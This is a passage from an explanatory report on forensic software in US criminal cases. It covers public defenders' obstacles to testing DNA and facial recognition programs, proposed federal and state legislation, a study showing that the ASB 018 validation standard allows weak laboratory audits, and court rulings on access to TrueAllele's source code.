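The researcher Angèle Christin, however, found in 2017 that judges often ignored risk assessment tools, partly because they distrusted software from companies they knew nothing about. Jin and Salehi suggest that judges don't extend this distrust to forensic software because they already see forensic science as a tried and tested discipline. This explanation is plausible, but interviews with defenders can't establish it.

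### Finding and paying experts

All the public defenders said they needed expert witnesses to explain the software in court. But few qualified people work outside software companies and government laboratories, and those few get requests from all over the country.

Payment problems make it harder to find experts. In one lawyer's jurisdiction, the court could pay experts only at the end of the case, and some refused to work on those terms. State law there did allow defenders to ask a judge for the money without the prosecutor present. Without such a rule, a lawyer may have to reveal part of the defense's preparation to the prosecutor to explain why it needs an expert.

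Some defenders don't look for an expert. Two participants said that a lawyer who sees DNA evidence in the file may assume the case is hopeless and advise a plea, which suggests that the CSI effect also influences defense lawyers.

A lawyer whose office had its own technical staff described the difference as "night and day", because they could check an argument almost immediately. Another participant had watched analysts and attorneys struggle to communicate because the analysts didn't know which details mattered legally and the attorneys didn't understand the technology. This participant recommended having lawyers who specialize in working with experts. One of the lawyers who already did this said it wasn't officially part of their job. A shared testing tool like the one Abebe and colleagues propose would save work for an office with such a specialist, but an office without one might not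 know what to enter or how to use the results.

### Evidence that disappears before anyone tests it

Even a lawyer who overcomes these obstacles may not get to test the software. Five participants described prosecutors or companies removing the software evidence from a case, or prosecutors offering plea deals that were hard to reject. This often happened soon after a judge granted the defense access to important information or a chance to challenge the software in court.

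A defender has a duty to get the best outcome for the current client. If the prosecutor drops a DNA result, the case against that client is weaker, and it would be wrong to object just because a hearing might have produced information useful to someone else. A good plea offer is similar, except that the client gives up the chance of an acquittal. Either way, no one examines the program, no judge rules on it, and the next lawyer has to start from the beginning. Several participants had mixed feelings about outcomes they had accepted or even worked for.

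This can also distort the legal record. Suppose defenders challenge a program in 50 cases and have strong objections in ten of them. If prosecutors withdraw the evidence or settle in those ten, judges rule only on the 40 weaker challenges. A later judge may see many decisions admitting the program and conclude that it has survived serious scrutiny. The exclusions in *Ortiz* and *Johnston* show that some strong challenges reach a ruling, but no one knows how many end before a judge can rule on them.

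Prosecutors may have other reasons for these decisions, such as having enough evidence without the software or thinking that a long hearing isn't worthwhile. They also routinely offer pleas in cases that involve no software. The timing that defenders described suggests, but doesn't prove, that prosecutors or companies were protecting the program. The effect on later defendants is the same whatever the motive, because the information still isn't disclosed.

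### Independent tests and the Justice in Forensic Algorithms Act

Jin and Salehi recommend that the law require rigorous, independent evaluation of CFS before anyone uses it in casework. Useful information about a program would then no longer depend on one client's willingness to go through with a challenge, which would relieve defenders of the conflict over withdrawn evidence. The evaluation wouldn't replace tests chosen for a particular case.

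They also want researchers to design evaluations with defenders, who know where the software is used. Participants suggested testing gunshot detectors in local conditions and DNA programs on local populations. Participants also wanted to know how often a method gives an inconclusive answer and how far off a wrong result can be, which an error rate alone doesn't show.

Jin and Salehi's other main recommendation concerns the scope of new laws. They warn that a law that defines the software it covers in terms of "evidence" may not cover software that strongly influences a case without appearing at trial. Their example is the Justice in Forensic Algorithms Act, which defines CFS as software that uses an automated or semiautomated process "to process, analyze, or interpret evidence".

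How serious the problem is depends on what "evidence" means. If it includes security camera images that police collect during an investigation, the definition covers facial recognition. The Lobby News' *Justice in Forensic Algorithms Act of 2021* (2021) interprets the word this way, and a press release from the sponsor's office, *Black Box Algorithms’ Use in Criminal Justice System Tackled by Bill* (2024), lists faces in crime scene photos among the things forensic algorithms analyze. But a court could interpret "evidence" more narrowly, as what the prosecutor offers at trial.

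The latest text, the *Justice in Forensic Algorithms Act of 2024*, would give defendants any results from the software, a working copy of it, its source code and a record of its bugs. Software results would be admissible only if the developer and users had waived all legal claims against the defense for testing the program, which should resolve the problem of nondisclosure agreements. NIST would set standards and test programs on realistic samples, including incomplete and contaminated ones.

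The admissibility rule has two weaknesses, however. First, it applies to evidence that results from the software's analysis. In the facial recognition sequence, the prosecutor offers an eyewitness identification, so a judge could decide that the rule doesn't apply even if the bill covers the search. Second, the rule requires only that the developer submit the program for testing and make no material changes afterward. It sets no minimum score, so a program could do badly in NIST's tests and still meet the condition, although the defense could use the published results against it.

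Congress has never passed the bill. Representative Mark Takano, a California Democrat, introduced it in September 2019, according to his office's *Rep. Takano Introduces the Justice in Forensic Algorithms Act* (2019). The 2021 version did not advance beyond a House subcommittee. Takano and Dwight Evans of Pennsylvania reintroduced the bill in February 2024 with support from the Electronic Frontier Foundation and the Legal Aid Society. AGORA, a database of AI laws and policies, lists that version as defunct in *Justice in Forensic Algorithms Act of 2024* (2024). The Office of Rep. Mark Takano's *Press Releases* from October 2025 through October 2026 don't announce another attempt.

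A separate bill, the *Facial Recognition Act of 2025*, deals directly with investigative searches. Ted Lieu, another California Democrat, and four colleagues introduced it in July 2025. According to BillTrack50's summary, police would have to log their searches and use systems tested annually for accuracy, and could not treat a match as the sole basis for probable cause, the legal standard for an arrest. The logs could help a lawyer whose local police keep only eight results out of 200. But the rule on probable cause might do little about photo lineups, because officers could cite the witness's identification as a second basis even though the search produced the suspect. LegiScan's *Facial Recognition Act of 2025* (2025) shows no action on the bill since its referral to committee.

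State legislators are also considering the issue. In November 2026, Wooten (2026) reported in *NY lawmakers consider new rules for police use of artificial intelligence* that New York lawmakers were weighing how much oversight the public needs. The same month, Janoski (2026) reported in *NJ lawmakers want safeguards for police use of AI, facial recognition software* that sponsors of proposed safeguards in New Jersey wanted to find out how police use the technology before deciding on restrictions.

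## The 2026 paper on auditing standards, and the case for the software

Jin and Salehi recommended independent testing of forensic software before anyone uses it in casework. DNA laboratories already have to test PGS before they use it, and a published standard sets out what the tests must cover. In *Compliant But Unsatisfactory*, Jin and colleagues found that a laboratory can meet every requirement of that standard without establishing which kinds of sample the software handles acceptably.

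### What a laboratory has to do first

The developer of a PGS program carries out a developmental validation. Each laboratory then carries out an internal validation, which Jin and colleagues treat as a kind of audit. This validation is necessary because each laboratory sets up the software for its own instruments and procedures. It should establish the program's "operational range", the limits that the samples in *Ortiz* and *Johnston* exceeded.

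Laboratories that take part in CODIS, the FBI's DNA database system, must follow the FBI's quality assurance standards, which cover the validation of new methods in general. SWGDAM, a group of forensic DNA specialists, publishes more detailed guidelines for PGS. According to the National Academies proceedings, the guidelines call for tests that vary the amount of DNA, the number of contributors and each contributor's share, but let each laboratory choose the number of samples.

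Jin and colleagues studied ASB 018, which the standards board of the American Academy of Forensic Sciences published in 2020. Unlike the SWGDAM guidelines, it is registered with the American National Standards Institute, whose rules require openness, balance and consensus in drafting. The judge in *Anderson* cited compliance with both documents as a reason to admit the evidence.

ASB 018 requires an internal validation to address four properties:

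- accuracy: whether the program gives the same likelihood ratio as a hand calculation or another program
- sensitivity: whether it gives ratios that favor inclusion for people who did contribute
- specificity: whether it gives ratios that favor exclusion for people who did not
- precision: how much the ratio varies when the laboratory runs the same data again

The test samples must represent the laboratory's casework and include some poor-quality DNA.

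### How the authors examined five reports

The American Society of Crime Laboratory Directors keeps a public repository where laboratories can post their validation reports. Jin and colleagues estimated that about 100 reports on STRmix should exist, but they found only five in the repository. Two came from New York City's medical examiner, and the others from the Colorado Bureau of Investigation, the Palm Beach County Sheriff's Office and the Maryland State Police. They date from 2016 to 2024 and run to more than 280 pages.

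Jin listed every "shall" requirement in ASB 018 for a laboratory's internal validation and turned most of them into questions for assessing each report. Where the wording was ambiguous, she used the most permissive interpretation. For example, the standard requires "sufficient studies" of variability, and she accepted any test with at least two samples that captured one source of variability. On this basis, all five reports could pass.

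Laboratories had finished three of the five studies before the standard existed, and only Maryland claimed to comply with it. The result is therefore better evidence about the standard than about the laboratories, which could meet it without changing what they already did.

The authors then used the standard and its factsheet to work out the standards board's goals. They coded the reports for practices that fell short of those goals and searched the standard for the wording that allowed them. Anyone can check this analysis against the same documents, whereas the 2024 interviews relied on what defenders remembered and chose to tell. But the authors didn't run STRmix, so they can't show that it gives wrong answers more often than the laboratories reported.

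### One requirement: the number of contributors

ASB 018 requires a laboratory to "consider the effect of overestimating and underestimating the number of contributors". A laboratory can comply by rerunning a few samples with the wrong number and noting whether the ratios rise or fall. It doesn't have to measure how often a wrong estimate leads to a wrong conclusion.

In their main tests, Palm Beach and Maryland gave the program the true number of contributors, which they knew because the test mixtures came from known donors. An analyst with a crime-scene sample has to estimate it. New York and Colorado used analysts' estimates, which can affect the results. According to New York's 2021 report, analysts underestimated the number in 25 of 40 five-person mixtures, and several of the program's false negatives (results that point away from someone who did contribute) came from such mixtures.

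Suppose a program gives a false negative in 2% of comparisons when the number is right and in 20% when it is too low. A laboratory that always enters the true number will report an error rate of 2%. If its analysts underestimate as often as New York's did, the rate in casework will be

(15/40 × 2%) + (25/40 × 20%) ≈ 13%

The laboratory could satisfy the requirement by adding one experiment in which a ratio fell from a million to ten thousand after an analyst entered four contributors instead of five. A judge would learn that a wrong estimate can change the answer, but not that the error rate in casework was more than six times the reported one, or how often a wrong estimate implicates someone who did not contribute.

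New York's laboratory argued that a trained analyst would notice the odd results and run the program again, and Bille made a similar argument at the National Academies workshop. That may be true, but the laboratory didn't test how often analysts notice. In Colorado, it isn't clear whose analysts took part. According to the memo that opens the report, ESR, the New Zealand institute that helped develop STRmix, submitted the summary and data files. ASB 018 doesn't clearly prohibit this.

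### Error rates without a limit

The reports contain error rates. Maryland found false positives (results that implicate a non-contributor) in up to 1.3% of comparisons and false negatives in up to 16%, and concluded that the software had performed "as expected". But it had not said in advance what rates would be too high. All five reports state that ratios for true contributors should be "high" without defining the word.

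New York's report on an earlier version of STRmix described its false positives as "not a failure of STRmix". Jin and colleagues criticize this wording, but the laboratory has a reasonable argument. Some people resemble a mixture by chance, so even a perfect program will sometimes give a non-contributor a ratio above 1. If the program's model is sound, the probability that an unrelated non-contributor gets a ratio of at least k is

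P(LR ≥ k | H₂) ≤ 1/k

This follows from the definition of the ratio. Any result with a ratio of at least k is at least k times as probable under H₁ as under H₂. The probabilities of all such results add up to at most 1 under H₁, so they add up to at most 1/k under H₂. In 10,000 comparisons with unrelated non-contributors, a sound program should therefore produce no more than ten ratios of 1,000 or higher on average.

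So a false positive doesn't by itself prove that the software malfunctioned. But laboratories could use the same rule to set a limit before testing, since ten such ratios would be acceptable and fifty would be a serious warning. Jin and colleagues ask for a threshold that the software could fail to meet, but they don't call for a particular one.

Some laboratories set a range of ratios to report as inconclusive, such as 0.001 to 1,000 in New York's 2021 report. This protects defendants from weak false positives but not from those with very large ratios, which are more likely when a non-contributor shares many DNA lengths with a true contributor, as a brother might. Colorado and Maryland made mixtures from relatives to test this. The other reports say only that the amount of sharing varied, which would be true of almost any set of mixtures.

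The number of test samples also differed widely. New York's 2021 study used 169 two-person and 40 five-person mixtures, while Maryland used 30 and 17. New York tested precision with eight samples and Maryland with one. A laboratory that sees no problem in 17 mixtures can rule out, with 95% confidence, only a problem that affects more than about 16% of such mixtures, by the formula in the discussion of the 2022 proposal. With 40 mixtures, the figure is about 7%. No laboratory explained why its number was sufficient, and ASB 018 doesn't require an explanation.

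None of the five reports used the errors it found to rule out a kind of sample. After several false negatives, Colorado advised analysts to "exhibit caution" in similar situations. Such advice is of little use to a defense lawyer, because the argument that succeeded in *Ortiz* requires a stated limit that the sample exceeds.

### Recommendations and limits

Jin and colleagues recommend that standards bodies state their goals in detail, then check whether someone could comply with the wording without meeting those goals. A standard should specify who must perform each task and set a minimum amount of work instead of using words such as "consider." It should also require the steps that other requirements depend on. ASB 018, for example, requires laboratories to test the range of samples they intend to analyze, but not to document that range. If it did, a laboratory that never handles five-person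 mixtures still wouldn't have to test them, but it would have to record that they are outside its range.

They also want defense lawyers and independent scientists to help write the standards. Laboratories have good reasons to want flexible rules, since their equipment and caseloads differ, but flexibility also lets them keep inadequate practices.

The permissive interpretation shows the least the standard could allow, and an accreditation inspector might demand more. The sample is also small, comes from laboratories that chose to publish, and covers only STRmix. Jin and colleagues think other STRmix laboratories may have similar problems, because the five reports share much of their wording and STRmix's developers supply a template.

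A laboratory might also set its limits in its operating procedures instead of its validation report, for example by instructing analysts not to analyze certain mixtures. Under SWGDAM's guidelines, validation data should inform those procedures, but the authors studied only the validation reports. Two of the authors, Dan Krane and Nathaniel Adams, often testify as expert witnesses in cases that involve PGS. They know laboratories' practices well but are not disinterested.

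### The case for the software

Developers and laboratories can answer that the studies, whatever their gaps, show that the software works. Maryland's false positive rate of at most 1.3% is low, and its much higher false negative rate mostly favors defendants, because a false negative suggests that someone who contributed DNA did not. In its guidelines, SWGDAM also tells laboratories to compare PGS with the method it replaces. That is the right test for deciding whether to adopt the software, and PGS can do well on it even if some of its ratios are unreliable.

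Developers have not always accepted that a laboratory's internal validation is necessary. In *Florida v. Daniels*, the defendant tried to exclude TrueAllele results because no one had performed the internal validation that, he argued, national standards required. Cybergenetics called the standard irrelevant to its technology. According to *TrueAllele® Admissibility*, a list of rulings on Cybergenetics' website, the judge admitted TrueAllele after a *Frye* hearing in October 2018. The case predates ASB 018, but it shows that a court may admit PGS results despite a dispute over internal validation.

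The companies also cite their record in court. Cybergenetics' June press release, *TrueAllele Reliability Upheld in Over 50 Admissibility Challenges* (2026), gives the company's own count. Its *Appellate Decisions* (2026) says that these rulings came from 17 states and five federal districts, and that higher courts agreed in all nine appeals. The federal appeals court for the Third Circuit affirmed one of the nine, *Anderson*, on March 26, 2026. According to Forensic Magazine's *How Courts Decide When Computer DNA Evidence is Reliable*, the opinion is precedential, so it binds federal trial courts in Pennsylvania, New Jersey and Delaware. The makers of STRmix earlier claimed at least 35 successful hearings.

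### What a ruling establishes

When a judge admits PGS results, the prosecution has met the test for letting a jury hear them. Even under *Daubert*, no rule sets a maximum error rate, and the prosecution only has to show that the method is more likely than not to be reliable. A jury can't learn from a ruling under *Frye* or *Daubert* how often the program implicates the wrong person in, say, four-person mixtures with 50 picograms of DNA. That rate depends on the sample, which is why the judge in *Lewis* admitted only some of the results.

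Fifty rulings are also not independent tests of the software. A Colorado judge who admitted STRmix results noted that courts in at least 11 jurisdictions had already found such evidence reliable enough for a jury. If later judges rely on earlier ones in this way, the count can grow without new evidence about accuracy. The count also leaves out cases in which prosecutors withdrew the results before a ruling, as some defenders interviewed by Jin and Salehi described.

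Defense lawyers and their experts have had many chances to persuade a judge that TrueAllele is fundamentally unsound, and by the company's count they have failed each time. This record makes a gross defect in the general method less likely. It is much weaker evidence that the program works on unusual samples, especially if the defense could not examine the program properly.

### Access to the source code

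Courts have usually refused to order that examination. *Barriers to Evidence in AI-Related Cases and the Privatization of Proof* (Cen, Ismael and Zheng, 2026) surveys the 24 proceedings in which the parties contested access to TrueAllele's source code. Judges declined to order disclosure in 21 of them.

In *People v. Superior Court (Chubbs)*, a California appeals court ruled in 2015 that a defendant could not obtain TrueAllele's code for a hearing on the software's reliability. The court reasoned that the defense already understood the software's method, which patents and published articles described. It also considered the validation studies and expert testimony sufficient. Most of that evidence came from Perlin, Cybergenetics' chief executive, who testified for the prosecution.

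Cen and colleagues object that programmers can turn the same published method into many different programs, including faulty ones. For example, the documentation for New York's FST did not mention the function that discarded data. A New Jersey appeals court relied partly on that history in *State v. Pickett* (2021), when it gave the defense access to TrueAllele's code. The court also thought a defendant should not have to rely on a developer's studies to challenge that developer's product. The two courts reached opposite results even though both applied tests based on *Frye*.

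To run the tests in the 2022 proposal, the defense needs a working copy of the program more than its source code. Cybergenetics' *TrueAllele helps over 700 agencies unlock hidden information from DNA evidence* says the company gives legal teams executable software, subject to its access policies. That access, like the company's free trial, helps only if it allows enough runs for the tests.

Proposed federal Rule 707, on machine-generated evidence, would probably change little here, because it covers output offered without an expert witness, and an analyst usually presents PGS results. In May 2026 the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026) redrafted the rule and postponed it for further study. Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* describes officials as "inching toward mothballing" the project.
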